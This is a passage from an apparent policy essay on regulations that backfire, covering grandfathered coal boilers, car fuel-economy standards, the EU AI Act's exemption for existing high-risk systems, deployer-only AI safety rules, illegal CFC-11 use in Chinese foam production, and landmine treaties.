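The best-known example is New Source Review, which the US Congress created in 1977 when it amended the Clean Air Act. A company that wants to build a large coal-fired boiler must get a permit and remove up to 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide that its coal would otherwise release. This gas damages lungs and causes acid rain. In practice, meeting the limit requires a scrubber, a device that removes the gas from the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler costs $25 million to $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run. Getting a permit for a new coal boiler took another 16 months on average between 2002 and 2014.

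Power companies' boilers were exempt if construction had begun before September 18, 1978. They still had to follow state rules, and some also had to meet a looser federal limit from 1971. An owner could lose the exemption by making a major modification that increased the boiler's emissions.

Congress expected the exemption to matter less as old boilers closed. At the time, people thought a boiler would last about 30 years, and Senator Howard Baker told a hearing that most of the 200 coal plants already over 20 years old would be gone in another 5 to 20 years. But over 40 percent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

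Boilers may simply have lasted longer than expected, so Bialek and colleagues compared exempt boilers with boilers that had to comply. Their data covered 1,238 boilers at 429 plants between 1985 and 2017. They adjusted for each boiler's age and size, growth in electricity demand, the price of gas relative to coal, and other pollution rules, including state limits, which they compiled from old regulations. They estimated how the exemption affected a boiler's chance of closing in a given year, the hours it ran, and the sulphur dioxide it released per hour.

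The final version of *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) found that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent. That implies a yearly chance of about 4 percent without the exemption and 1.6 percent with it. At those rates, 72 of every 100 exempt boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with 44 of every 100 others. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 48 days. The study estimates that the extra sulphur dioxide causes up to $2.5 billion in damage a year.

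The 2022 draft estimated 1.5 percentage points, about 800 hours and damage of up to $65 billion a year. The estimated effects on boilers grew between the two versions, while the damage estimate fell by 96 percent, so the finding that the exemption kept boilers open is more reliable than any estimate of the damage it caused.

Even that finding appears only after adjusting for differences such as age and size. In the raw data, exempt boilers were more likely to have retired and ran for fewer hours, as one would expect of older and smaller machines. Bialek and colleagues argue that any remaining error probably makes the effect look too small, because newer boilers are more efficient and should have lasted longer. In their data, boilers that started up between 1983 and 1992, most of which had to comply, were slightly less likely to survive until 2014 than those from the decade before, which age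 alone would not explain.

The study also compares the actual programme with one that covered every boiler from the start, not with having no programme. The $2.5 billion is therefore the cost of the exemption and doesn't show whether New Source Review increased pollution overall. Boilers with scrubbers may close sooner because they are more expensive to run. That would widen the gap between the two groups even if exempt boilers lasted no longer than they would have without any rule.

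Other researchers have found weaker effects. In *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, Bushnell and Wolfram (2006) compared areas with stricter and looser requirements for new plants. If exemptions keep old plants open, plants in strict areas should retire less often, because replacing them costs more. Bushnell and Wolfram found that they retired more often. But a replacement can be built elsewhere, so they also looked at neighbouring areas. Plants in strict areas were much less likely to retire if the neighbouring areas were strict too. This fits the theory, though Bushnell and Wolfram called the evidence only suggestive.

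Stavins reviewed the earlier research and found better evidence that these rules delay replacement than that they increase pollution. One study found that environmental regulation raised the average age of power plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983, but that plant age mostly had no significant effect on emissions. One possible reason is that new coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so keeping old plants may have added little pollution.

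The exemption could also discourage owners from improving old plants, since a major modification would end it. For years the government rarely enforced this condition, and some companies rebuilt their plants piece by piece. According to court documents, by the late 1980s some of Duke Energy's exempt plants had deteriorated so badly that they were often or always out of service. The company replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers instead of scrapping the plants, and the work cost several times as much as the whole generating unit originally had.

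In 1999 the US government sued seven power companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority for making major modifications to plants without permits. Companies then worried that ordinary improvements might also count as major modifications. Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a more efficient design that would produce more electricity from the same fuel. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency decided that the replacement would bring the plant under New Source Review, and the company avoided that only by agreeing not to run the plant more than before.

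In *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (2012), Bushnell and Wolfram tested how common this was by comparing plants at risk with plants that already had scrubbers and so had little to lose. They found that stricter enforcement reduced investment at the plants at risk, but they found no clear effect on emissions or other spending. Cases like Detroit Edison's don't seem to have been common enough to make the air measurably dirtier.

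A rule that covers old and new plants alike can avoid this problem. In 1990 Congress set a total limit on sulphur dioxide from power plants and required plants, first the largest and later nearly all, to hold a permit for each ton they released. Owners then had to pay for pollution from old boilers just as they did for new ones. Existing companies got many permits free, which is a form of grandfathering, but they kept receiving them even after closing a plant, so the free permits gave them no reason to keep an old boiler running.

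CATF (2026), an environmental campaign group, reports that the US Department of Energy has begun ordering coal plants to run past their planned retirement dates. The group considers the orders unlawful. Because these orders also keep some old plants open, the current age of American coal plants is poor evidence about the effects of New Source Review.

### Cars

Pollution and fuel-economy standards for cars also usually apply only to new ones. Meeting the standards makes new cars more expensive, so some people buy used cars instead. This raises the price of used cars, which gives their owners more reason to repair them. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after the researcher who analysed it in 1982.

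Suppose an old car would sell for $3,000 in working order and $500 as scrap. If it needs a $2,700 repair, its owner will scrap it, because the repair adds only $2,500 to its value. If a standard for new cars raises the old car's price in working order to $3,300, the same repair adds $2,800 and becomes worth doing. The car stays on the road with its old engine and pollution controls.

Stavins describes how Gruenspecht applied this to the American standards of 1981. Gruenspecht estimated how new-car sales and scrapping respond to prices, and combined the results with an estimate of how much the standards added to the price of a car. He calculated that new-car sales would fall by 2 to 5 percent over five years. Compared with having no standards, carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1 percent higher over the first four years and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2 percent higher, while nitrogen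 oxides would fall from the start. By 1990, carbon monoxide would be 4.5 percent lower and hydrocarbons 15 percent lower. The standards would therefore backfire for two of the three pollutants, but only slightly and temporarily. Most of these figures were forecasts, since he published the work in 1982.

In 2001 Gruenspecht predicted a larger failure for a Californian requirement that carmakers sell a certain share of zero-emission vehicles. Carmakers would have covered the cost by charging more for other cars, which would have cut new-car sales by 2 to 3 percent. He calculated that the extra pollution from older cars would have exceeded the reduction from the electric ones. The requirement would have lowered the average new car's emissions only slightly at that time, so even a small delay in replacing old cars would have outweighed the benefit.

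These calculations all depend on how strongly scrapping responds to used-car prices, which for a long time nobody had measured well. In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, Jacobsen and van Benthem estimated this response from American car registrations and used-car prices between 1999 and 2009, counting a car as scrapped when it disappeared from the registrations. About 1.6 percent of two-year-old cars disappeared in a year, compared with 14.4 percent of 19-year-old cars.

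Simply comparing used-car prices with scrapping would be misleading, because scrapping also affects prices. If mechanics start charging more, for example, owners will scrap more cars, and the shortage can push used-car prices up. Higher prices would then appear alongside more scrapping, although they normally reduce it. Jacobsen and van Benthem therefore looked only at price changes caused by the cost of petrol. When petrol gets more expensive, a used car that burns a lot of it loses value compared with an efficient one, for reasons unrelated to repair costs.

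They used these changes to estimate a scrap elasticity of about −0.7, which means that a 10 percent rise in a used car's value reduces its chance of being scrapped by about 7 percent. For a 19-year-old car, the yearly chance would fall from 14.4 to 13.4 percent.

Researchers modelled all the cars in the United States under a tighter fuel-economy standard for new ones, first with fixed scrapping rates and then with scrapping rates that responded to used-car prices. In the second version, old cars lasted longer, especially large ones, because manufacturers sold fewer large new cars and buyers who wanted one turned to the used market. The extra petrol burned offset 13 to 16 percent of the savings predicted by the first version.

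This offsets about 15 percent of the expected savings. The estimate comes from a model and assumes that car owners react to a price change caused by a new standard as they do to one caused by a change in petrol prices. But the effect would have to be more than six times as large to cancel the savings, so the estimate could be much too low without the standard backfiring.

In 2018 the US government used this research to support a very different conclusion, that fuel-economy standards for cars from model years 2021 to 2026 should be weakened. Its analysis cited the paper several times and predicted that weaker standards would leave the country with six million fewer cars in 2029. It also predicted that people would drive less, and that the reduction in crash deaths and damage would be worth $90.7 billion.

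Jacobsen and van Benthem (2018) objected in *Comment on fleet turnover modeling in the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* that their paper had never estimated the total number of cars, and that the government was wrong about whether that total would rise or fall. Weaker standards make new cars cheaper, which also lowers used-car prices. Some people without a car would then buy one, and Jacobsen and van Benthem saw no reason why lower prices would lead anyone to give up a car they already had. Owners would scrap old cars somewhat sooner, but not enough to reduce the total. If the government put the six million cars back into its calculation, they wrote, the $90.7 billion gain would probably drop to nearly zero.

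The government had also pointed out that its own model implied a loss of 12 to 18 percent through the used-car market, close to their 15 percent. They replied that the figures were not comparable, because the government had measured its loss against a version of the model in which scrapping rates could still change for other reasons.

Policies that also affect old cars avoid much of this problem. A petrol tax makes an inefficient old car more expensive to run, so its owner is more likely to scrap it. Gruenspecht calculated that adding a $250 payment for scrapping a 15-year-old car would result in lower emissions than the new-car standards alone.

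### High-risk AI systems in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets special requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including systems used in hiring, education and border control. Suppliers must show that a system meets these requirements before they sell it. Article 111 exempts systems already on the market when the requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly.

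The duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the preamble of the amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance had been harder than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Suppliers of stand-alone systems therefore have 16 more months to get products onto the market in time for the exemption.

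Under the amendments, a system counts as being on the market if its supplier sold just one unit before the deadline, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The supplier can then keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change. This is more generous than New Source Review, which let a company keep its 1975 boiler but not build another like it without a scrubber.

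The effect on employers could be similar to the effect on power companies. Suppose an employer in 2028 has a hiring tool that went on sale in 2026, costs €40,000 a year and wrongly rejects 60 of every 1,000 applicants. Without the law, a newer tool would cost €30,000 a year and wrongly reject 50, so the employer would switch. With the law, the newer tool has to be better and wrongly rejects only 30, but testing and paperwork raise its price to €45,000 a year. The employer then saves €5,000 a year by keeping the old tool, and wrongly rejects ten more of every 1,000 applicants than it would have without the law.

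The law has backfired for this employer, but others may buy the newer tool anyway, and each of them wrongly rejects 20 fewer applicants per thousand than it would have without the law. If all employers are the same size, the law does more harm than good only when over two-thirds of those that would have switched without it keep the old tool. If a quarter of them keep it, the law prevents an average of 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 10 = 12.5 wrong rejections per thousand applicants. It would prevent 20 if they all switched, so keeping the old tool offsets 37.5 percent of the gain.

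These numbers are invented. The duties have not begun, so nobody can yet measure how employers respond to them. Researchers may be able to tell sooner whether suppliers are rushing products out before the deadline, for instance by comparing launches of hiring tools with launches of similar office software that the law does not class as high-risk.

The effect may be smaller for AI than for power plants. A boiler from 1975 still produced the same electricity as a new one, but AI is improving so quickly that a tool from 2026 may look very poor by 2030, and an employer may replace it whatever the law requires. But the exemption may also discourage suppliers from improving their old tools, because a significant change would bring the full set of duties, even if it was meant to make the tool fairer. Stricter enforcement discouraged investment in old coal plants in much the same way.

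Setting an end date for the exemption would limit these problems, and the EU has done this in some cases. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that AI systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Older systems that generate text, images, audio or video had until December 2, 2026 to meet a rule on marking their output as AI-generated. A private employer, by contrast, can keep using an unchanged hiring tool indefinitely.

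### Rules that bind only the companies that adapt AI models

A rule can also exempt part of an industry based on what companies do, regardless of how old their equipment is. For many AI products, a developer builds a general-purpose model and another company, the deployer, adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. Many AI laws and bills treat developers and deployers differently, and some distinguish between them by the amount of computing power used in training.

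It may seem sensible to regulate only the deployer, since it knows how people will use the product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show with a mathematical model how this could make products less safe. In the simplest version, the developer brings the product to a safety level b0, and the deployer then raises it to b1. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Their profits are

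developer: d × r × b1 − c0 × b0²

deployer: (1 − d) × r × b1 − c1 × (b1 − b0)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of final safety, d is the developer's share of that revenue, and c0 and c1 set the cost of safety work. Costs depend on the square of the improvement, so each further unit of improvement costs more than the one before.

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally, r is 4, and c0 and c1 are both 1. Each company then receives 2 for every unit of final safety. Without regulation, the developer raises the product's safety to 1 and the deployer adds another 1, so final safety is 2. Each company earns 4, spends 1 and makes a profit of 3.

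Now a law requires the deployer to reach at least 1.8, slightly below what the companies were already achieving. The developer can then stop all safety work. Before the law, stopping would have cut the developer's profit to 2, because the deployer would still have added only 1. With the law, the deployer has to do all the work up to 1.8. That costs it 3.24 out of revenue of 3.6, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer gets 3.6 and spends nothing, which leaves it better off than before, although the product is less safe.

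If the law instead requires the developer to reach 1.2 and the deployer to reach 2.4, each company spends 1.44, receives 4.8 and makes a profit of 3.36. That is more than either makes without regulation, and the product is safer. Neither company would do this voluntarily, because each would gain by doing a little less and leaving the rest to the other. A strict rule for the deployer alone could also bring the product to 2.4, but the developer would then do just enough to keep the deployer in business, leaving the deployer almost no profit.

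Laufer and colleagues also simulated one developer that supplies three deployers, with the companies choosing both how capable and how safe to make the product. A weak safety minimum for the deployers alone made two of the three products less safe and lowered total safety. A minimum for the developer alone made all three slightly safer. Setting a minimum for both kept that improvement and made the least safe product safer still.

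This is a theoretical result with no data on how AI companies behave. It assumes that customers pay for safety, that companies always obey the law, and that a single number can describe how safe a product is. Nobody in the model goes back to an older tool. Safety work moves from the developer to the deployer, which does less of it in total.

The rule also backfires only if the minimum it sets falls within a certain range. In the example with an equal split, that range is between 1.5 and 2, which is entirely below the level the companies reach without any law. A minimum below 1.5 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing its safety work, and a minimum above 2 makes the product safer. A regulator could therefore reduce the risk by finding out how safe products already are before deciding what to require.

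## Why some foam makers went back to banned CFC-11

Some foam makers in China kept using CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, after governments had agreed to stop producing it by 2010. Unlike the owners of old power plants, they had no legal exemption. Their use of CFC-11 undid only a small part of the benefit of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty behind the ban. But a narrower restriction, on the chemical that had replaced CFC-11 in foam, may have done more harm than good for several years if it caused even a modest share of the switch back to CFC-11.

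### From CFCs to HCFCs and HFCs

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops (Associated Press, 2018). Companies once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. These gases last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years and still supplies a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the ozone layer.

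Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, richer countries stopped making CFC-11 in 1996 and developing countries in 2010, with a few exceptions such as for asthma inhalers. Makers of rigid foam had used it as a blowing agent, the substance that fills the plastic with bubbles. Most switched to HCFC-141b, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC). HCFCs also contain chlorine, but they mostly break down before they reach the ozone layer. The Protocol rates a tonne of HCFC-141b as 11% as damaging to ozone as a tonne of CFC-11.

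HCFCs were meant only as a temporary replacement. Developing countries began limiting them in 2013, and many companies switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. Others chose hydrocarbons or water. So the Protocol mostly moved companies to newer substances that were less harmful to the ozone layer.

But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases. CustomsMobile, which reproduces US regulations, lists HFC-134a as causing 1,430 times as much warming as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and HFC-227ea 3,220 times as much. Governments therefore added the Kigali Amendment to the Protocol in 2016 to gradually reduce HFCs. It took effect in January 2019, and BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories* reports that it could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming. CFC-11 also warms the climate, about six times as much as HCFC-141b, so going back to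 it harms both the climate and the ozone layer.

### How scientists found the new emissions

Even with no new production, CFC-11 keeps escaping from old foam in buildings, refrigerators and landfills, but emissions should fall slowly as this stock runs down. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that emissions had risen instead. At remote measuring stations, the concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between 2015 and 2017. A simple model of the atmosphere implied that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from 54,000 to 67,000.

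Changes in air circulation could also have slowed the decline. Montzka and colleagues ran more detailed models with real weather data and found that circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50 percent, and in the models this happened only if emissions rose. Demolition of old buildings was an unlikely source, because the share of stored CFC-11 escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years.

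Measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii suggested that the gas was coming from eastern Asia. After 2012, autumn air that was high in CFC-11 also tended to be high in other industrial chemicals, and wind patterns indicated that this air had come from there.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to look for the source. They simulated how the wind would carry pollution to each station and worked out which emissions would best explain the measured spikes. CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts this rise at 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The rest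 may have come from places too far from any station for scientists to locate.

Illegal production must have been much larger than the extra emissions, because most of the gas stays inside the foam. TEAP (2019), the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel that advises the treaty's members, estimates that up to a quarter of the blowing agent escapes while rigid foam is being made. If a quarter escapes, 13,000 tonnes of emissions would mean 52,000 tonnes of use, which is near the middle of the panel's estimate of 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of new production a year.

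### Did limits on HCFC-141b cause the switch?

In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, contacted 25 companies in China that made foam or its ingredients. According to Global Insulation (2018), EIA found that 18 of them, in ten provinces, were using CFC-11. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reports that executives described this as normal in the industry. They said CFC-11 was cheaper and made better foam, and one company kept a stock of legal HCFC-141b just for show, according to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018).

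EIA suggested that up to 3,500 small and medium-sized companies might have switched because HCFC-141b had become scarce and officials rarely enforced the ban on CFC-11. One company representative said that HCFC-141b cost $150 a tonne more.

There is good evidence that companies used CFC-11. Executives had little reason to admit falsely to a crime, and EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* describes laboratory tests that found the gas in foam samples from companies it had investigated. Atmospheric measurements also support this. EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* reports that Chinese officials later checked 19 foam companies and found CFC-11 at only one, with six still under investigation. Some companies may have cleared out their stocks after the publicity. But EIA did not choose its companies at random, so we can't assume that 18 in every 25 foam makers used CFC-11.

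It is harder to show that the limits on HCFC-141b were the reason. TEAP considers the explanation plausible. A company that uses HCFC-141b can switch to CFC-11 with almost no change to its recipe or equipment. Hydrocarbons are flammable, and few small companies can afford the equipment to handle them safely. HFCs cost $8 to $11 a kilogram, while the panel had seen CFC-11 offered at $2.20 and HCFC-141b at $3.50 to $3.70. The CFC-11 price came from a single quote, though, and implies a price gap about nine times as large as the one the company gave EIA. The panel said it had not confirmed that the limits had led companies back to CFC-11 on a large scale.

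Limits on HCFC-141b can't explain all of the CFC-11 production, because some of it probably took place before the limits began in 2013. According to *CFC-11*, a summary by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, hidden production probably began around 2007 and ran at 10,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year until 2012. Some companies may never have stopped using CFC-11. The limits could still explain why production rose to between 40,000 and 70,000 tonnes a year after 2012.

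Based on the midpoint of each range, annual CFC-11 production rose by about 30,000 tonnes. Countries in Asia and the Pacific reported using 86,000 tonnes of HCFC-141b in 2012, 67,000 in 2013 and 49,000 in 2017. Their annual use therefore fell by 19,000 to 37,000 tonnes, depending on the starting year, which roughly matches the rise in CFC-11 production. But TEAP estimates that roughly two-thirds of the rigid foam production that moved away from HCFC-141b switched to hydrocarbons, water and other permitted substances. If that was also true in Asia, the remaining third could account for at most about 12,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, unless demand for foam was growing.

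Other regions faced the same kind of limits. Between 2012 and 2017, reported use of HCFC-141b fell by 43 percent in Asia and the Pacific, but by 59 percent in Latin America and 68 percent in Africa. If scarcity alone drove companies back to CFC-11, emissions should have risen in those regions too. Scientists found no significant rise in any other region that they could monitor well, although few stations cover Africa and Latin America. China was also the only country where TEAP found enough spare capacity to make carbon tetrachloride, the usual raw material for CFC-11, for large-scale CFC-11 production.

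European foam makers had a similar motive to return to an older chemical in 2004, when problems at a French factory caused a shortage of the substances that had replaced HCFC-141b. Plasteurope's *Renewed flare-up of the ozone depletion issue* reports that some asked the EU to let them use HCFC-141b again, and the EU refused. They may have asked for permission first because they expected officials to enforce the rules.

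After serious building fires in Asia around 2010, some companies may also have gone back to CFC-11 because they wrongly believed it would make foam less flammable. Small companies often buy drums of ready-mixed ingredients and may not know which blowing agent they contain. Where that happened, the supplier chose the substitute, as dealers probably did with nitazenes.

The limits on HCFC-141b probably gave some companies another reason to use CFC-11, but we can't tell how many from this evidence. Cheap, illegally supplied CFC-11 and weak enforcement seem at least as important.

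### How much of the benefit was lost

The Protocol clearly reduced CFC-11 emissions overall, despite the illegal production. The world emitted about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s and 54,000 a year in 2002–2012, so an extra 13,000 tonnes undid about 4 percent of the reduction. The offset was larger when measured by production, since illegal output of 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes was between 10 and 20 percent of the peak. Both figures probably overstate the loss, because they assume that use would not have grown without the treaty and leave out the treaty's effect on every other ozone-depleting chemical.

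The UNEP Ozone Secretariat estimates that companies secretly made 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes of CFC-11 between 2007 and 2019, of which around 300,000 tonnes may still be in foam. That would add 20 percent to the worldwide stock, which will leak for decades unless someone destroys it. Even so, the Secretariat expects only a small delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

The limits on HCFC-141b look worse when we consider them separately. HCFC-141b does only 11 percent as much ozone damage as CFC-11, so the limits would increase ozone damage if CFC-11 replaced, tonne for tonne, more than 11 percent of the HCFC-141b they removed.

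We can roughly estimate the limits' net effect on the ozone layer from TEAP's figures for developing countries, which used about 197,000 tonnes less HCFC-141b between 2013 and 2017 than they would have at the 2012 rate. That reduction prevented as much ozone damage as avoiding 22,000 tonnes of CFC-11 would. Illegal production of CFC-11 over the same period was about 150,000 tonnes higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. If the limits caused even a seventh of that increase, they did the ozone layer more harm than good over those years.

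This calculation uses the midpoints of two wide ranges and covers only the first five years. The true increase could have been close to zero or twice as large. The savings from using less HCFC-141b continue every year, while most of the illegal CFC-11 production seems to have stopped. If the limits caused half of the increase, savings at the 2017 rate would take about 14 years to make up for it.

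### Why emissions fell again

After the 2018 findings, China stepped up inspections and introduced new laboratory tests for CFC-11 in products. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, close to their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes, below the 2008–2012 level of 7,200. Enforcement is the most likely reason, since the drop came soon after the crackdown and before the pandemic slowed the economy. But EIA's *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions*, a 2021 briefing, notes that the illegal activity Chinese authorities reported finding was too small to explain emissions on this scale. Much of the production may have stopped without anyone identifying the producers.

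Scientists could detect the cheating because CFC-11 has almost no natural sources and spreads around the world. A station in Hawaii can pick up a factory's emissions whether or not the local government reports them. Several stations had also been measuring CFC-11 for decades, whereas laboratories can miss a new street drug because they aren't testing for it. Finding the source took another year after the first paper and depended on having two stations downwind of eastern China.

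It also probably helped that much of the CFC-11 came from a limited number of producers. Inspecting 3,500 foam workshops would be difficult, but far fewer factories make carbon tetrachloride or are equipped to produce CFC-11 on a large scale. TEAP thought tiny workshops alone were unlikely to have made 50,000 tonnes a year, though some may have contributed.

Foam makers who gave up CFC-11 also had alternatives. HCFC-141b was still legal for many products, and larger companies had shown that hydrocarbons worked. Some foam makers may have gone back to HCFC-141b. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* (Prinn, 2023) shows that measured emissions of that gas rose while reported production fell, although old foam could also be the source.

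Good monitoring does not always lead to a quick solution. The same kind of measurement that revealed the CFC-11 problem also revealed excess emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories release as waste when they make HCFC-22, a common refrigerant. CFC-11 emissions fell in 2019, but according to EIA's *Chemical Nightmare*, scientists estimated HFC-23 emissions that year at 17,200 tonnes. That was still about eight times the 2,200 tonnes implied by countries' reports.

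China planned to ban HCFC-141b in spray foam from July 1, 2026, according to the consultancy CIRS. TEAP had identified spray foam as one of the products for which companies would find it hardest to switch to something safer, so measurements in South Korea and Japan over the next few years should show whether any companies return to CFC-11.

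## Treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and tear gas in war

Weapons treaties bind only the governments that join them, and some of the heaviest users of the banned weapons never joined. The foam makers who used CFC-11, by contrast, broke a rule that their own government had accepted. The treaties have probably pushed fewer armies and rebels toward cruder weapons than critics feared. Ukraine's army returned to older weapons mainly because it was short of ammunition. An American limit on cluster munitions led to a safer rocket, though it also left a large stock of old shells in storage.

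### What the Mine Ban Treaty forbids

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person touches it or comes close. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, which 122 countries signed in December 1997, members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer such mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though many have had extensions. Mines meant for vehicles and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control remain legal. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), a yearly survey by the campaign that pushed for the treaty, explains that the ban covers every device that its victim sets off, whether it was made in a factory or a workshop and however long it is meant to last.

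The United States, which never joined, objected to that last point. It has mines that destroy themselves after four hours to about two weeks, and whose batteries run down if the timer fails. American officials argued that these mines pose little danger to civilians after a battle, whereas a cheap mine with a simple pressure fuse can stay live for decades. In 2004 the US government decided to give up long-lasting mines by the end of 2010 and keep the short-lived ones. On this view, a total ban removes the less harmful product along with the worse one. Critics of a ban on autonomous weapons make a similar case.

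The argument depends on the timers working. The Pentagon put their failure rate at about 1 in 10,000. American forces scattered roughly 118,000 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War, so about 12 should have failed. But a 2002 review by the US General Accounting Office reported that a clearance company had found nearly 2,000 in one of Kuwait's seven sectors. That implies a failure rate of at least 1.7 percent, which is still far better than a mine with no timer.

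Supporters of the total ban also point out that a short-lived mine is as dangerous to a child as to a soldier while it is live. Deminers can't see whether a timer has worked, so they have to treat each mine as dangerous. And if one country could keep its special mines, others would want exceptions too.

In November 2024 the United States announced that it would send Ukraine antipersonnel mines, although its 2022 policy ruled this out. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that the Ukrainians were already making their own mines, and that American ones would be safer because they don't stay active for long. If he was right, supplying American mines should have reduced the use of home-made ones. ICBL-CMC found photographs and videos of American mines in Ukrainian hands from January 2025, but also several reports of Ukrainian units using home-made mines that April and May. The American mines therefore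 didn't end home production. They may have reduced it, but the United States never said how many it sent, and nobody has a reliable count of the home-made ones.

### Casualties since the ban

Common Dreams, an American news site, quotes the campaign's count of 165,724 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives since the treaty took effect in 1999, or about 6,400 a year up to 2024. Recorded casualties fell from around 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose sharply from 2015 as wars spread in Syria, Yemen, Libya and elsewhere.

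The latest survey, *Landmine Monitor 2026*, counted 6,929 casualties in 2025, the most since 2020. This was 10 percent more than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the mine-clearance charity MAG. Deaths rose by only about ten, to 1,955, according to *Antallet af ofre for landminer er det højeste i fem år* (2026), a Danish news report by B.T.

Most of the increase came from Syria. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that casualties there rose to 1,602 as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government. The figure for 2024 was 1,015, so Syria accounts for 587 of the 650 additional casualties worldwide. Myanmar had the most casualties, 1,891, slightly fewer than in 2024. Neither country has joined the treaty. The recent rise is therefore weak evidence on whether the ban pushes people toward worse weapons,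 since much of it comes from people walking over ground that earlier fighting had contaminated.

Improvised mines, which are made by armed groups and sometimes soldiers, caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, or 33 percent of the total. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540, or 25 percent. Most of the rest involved other leftover explosives or mines of unknown type. Improvised mines have been the largest single cause for almost a decade.

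### Why armed groups make their own mines

The treaty may partly explain why armed groups built cruder mines in place of factory-made ones. ICBL-CMC reports that members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, which nobody can now steal or sell. It lists only 12 countries as actual or possible producers, compared with more than 50 before the treaty, and legal trade in antipersonnel mines has almost stopped. A rebel group that might once have bought mines from a friendly government would find that much harder today.

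Armed groups were making mines long before the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The Viet Cong built them from unexploded American bombs, and Colombian guerrillas had their own designs by the 1990s. The ingredients are cheap and easy to find, and a group can adapt a home-made mine to its target. Most of the growth in improvised mines came more than ten years after the treaty, during wars in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen in which insurgents faced much better-armed opponents. Those insurgents would have wanted hidden explosives whether or not factories still sold mines.

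Current conflicts show that groups also improvise mines where factory-made ones are available. In Myanmar, the army makes its own mines, and its opponents captured some every month between January 2022 and August 2025, according to photographs ICBL-CMC reviewed. Groups there still make their own. Maoist rebels in India also use improvised mines, even though the treaty, which India never joined, did not shrink the government's stock or make it harder to steal from.

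Ukraine is an even stronger counterexample. Its government still had close to 3.4 million factory-made mines when it last reported its stock, but Ukrainian units make new types for drones to drop. One is 3D-printed, and another shoots out four tripwires after it lands. An advertisement from March 2024 offered simpler mines for 100 hryvnia each, about $2.50, in orders of a thousand. Some of these devices are newer and more sophisticated than the Soviet mines in storage, so home-made mines are not always a return to older technology.

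Scarcity probably contributed, especially for groups without a foreign supplier or an army to steal from, but it can't be the main explanation everywhere. A proper test would compare groups that relied on imported mines before 1997 with groups that already made their own. If the treaty caused the switch, home production should have grown more among the groups that relied on imports. This test would resemble the comparison between American states with more and less OxyContin misuse, but reliable records of what rebels used in the 1990s would be hard to find.

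Improvised mines can be worse than factory-made ones. They often contain more explosive, and some have so little metal that detectors miss them. Their makers seldom map where they are laid, and deminers can't look up the design in a manual. But many improvised mines rely on batteries that eventually run down, though the old explosives can remain dangerous.

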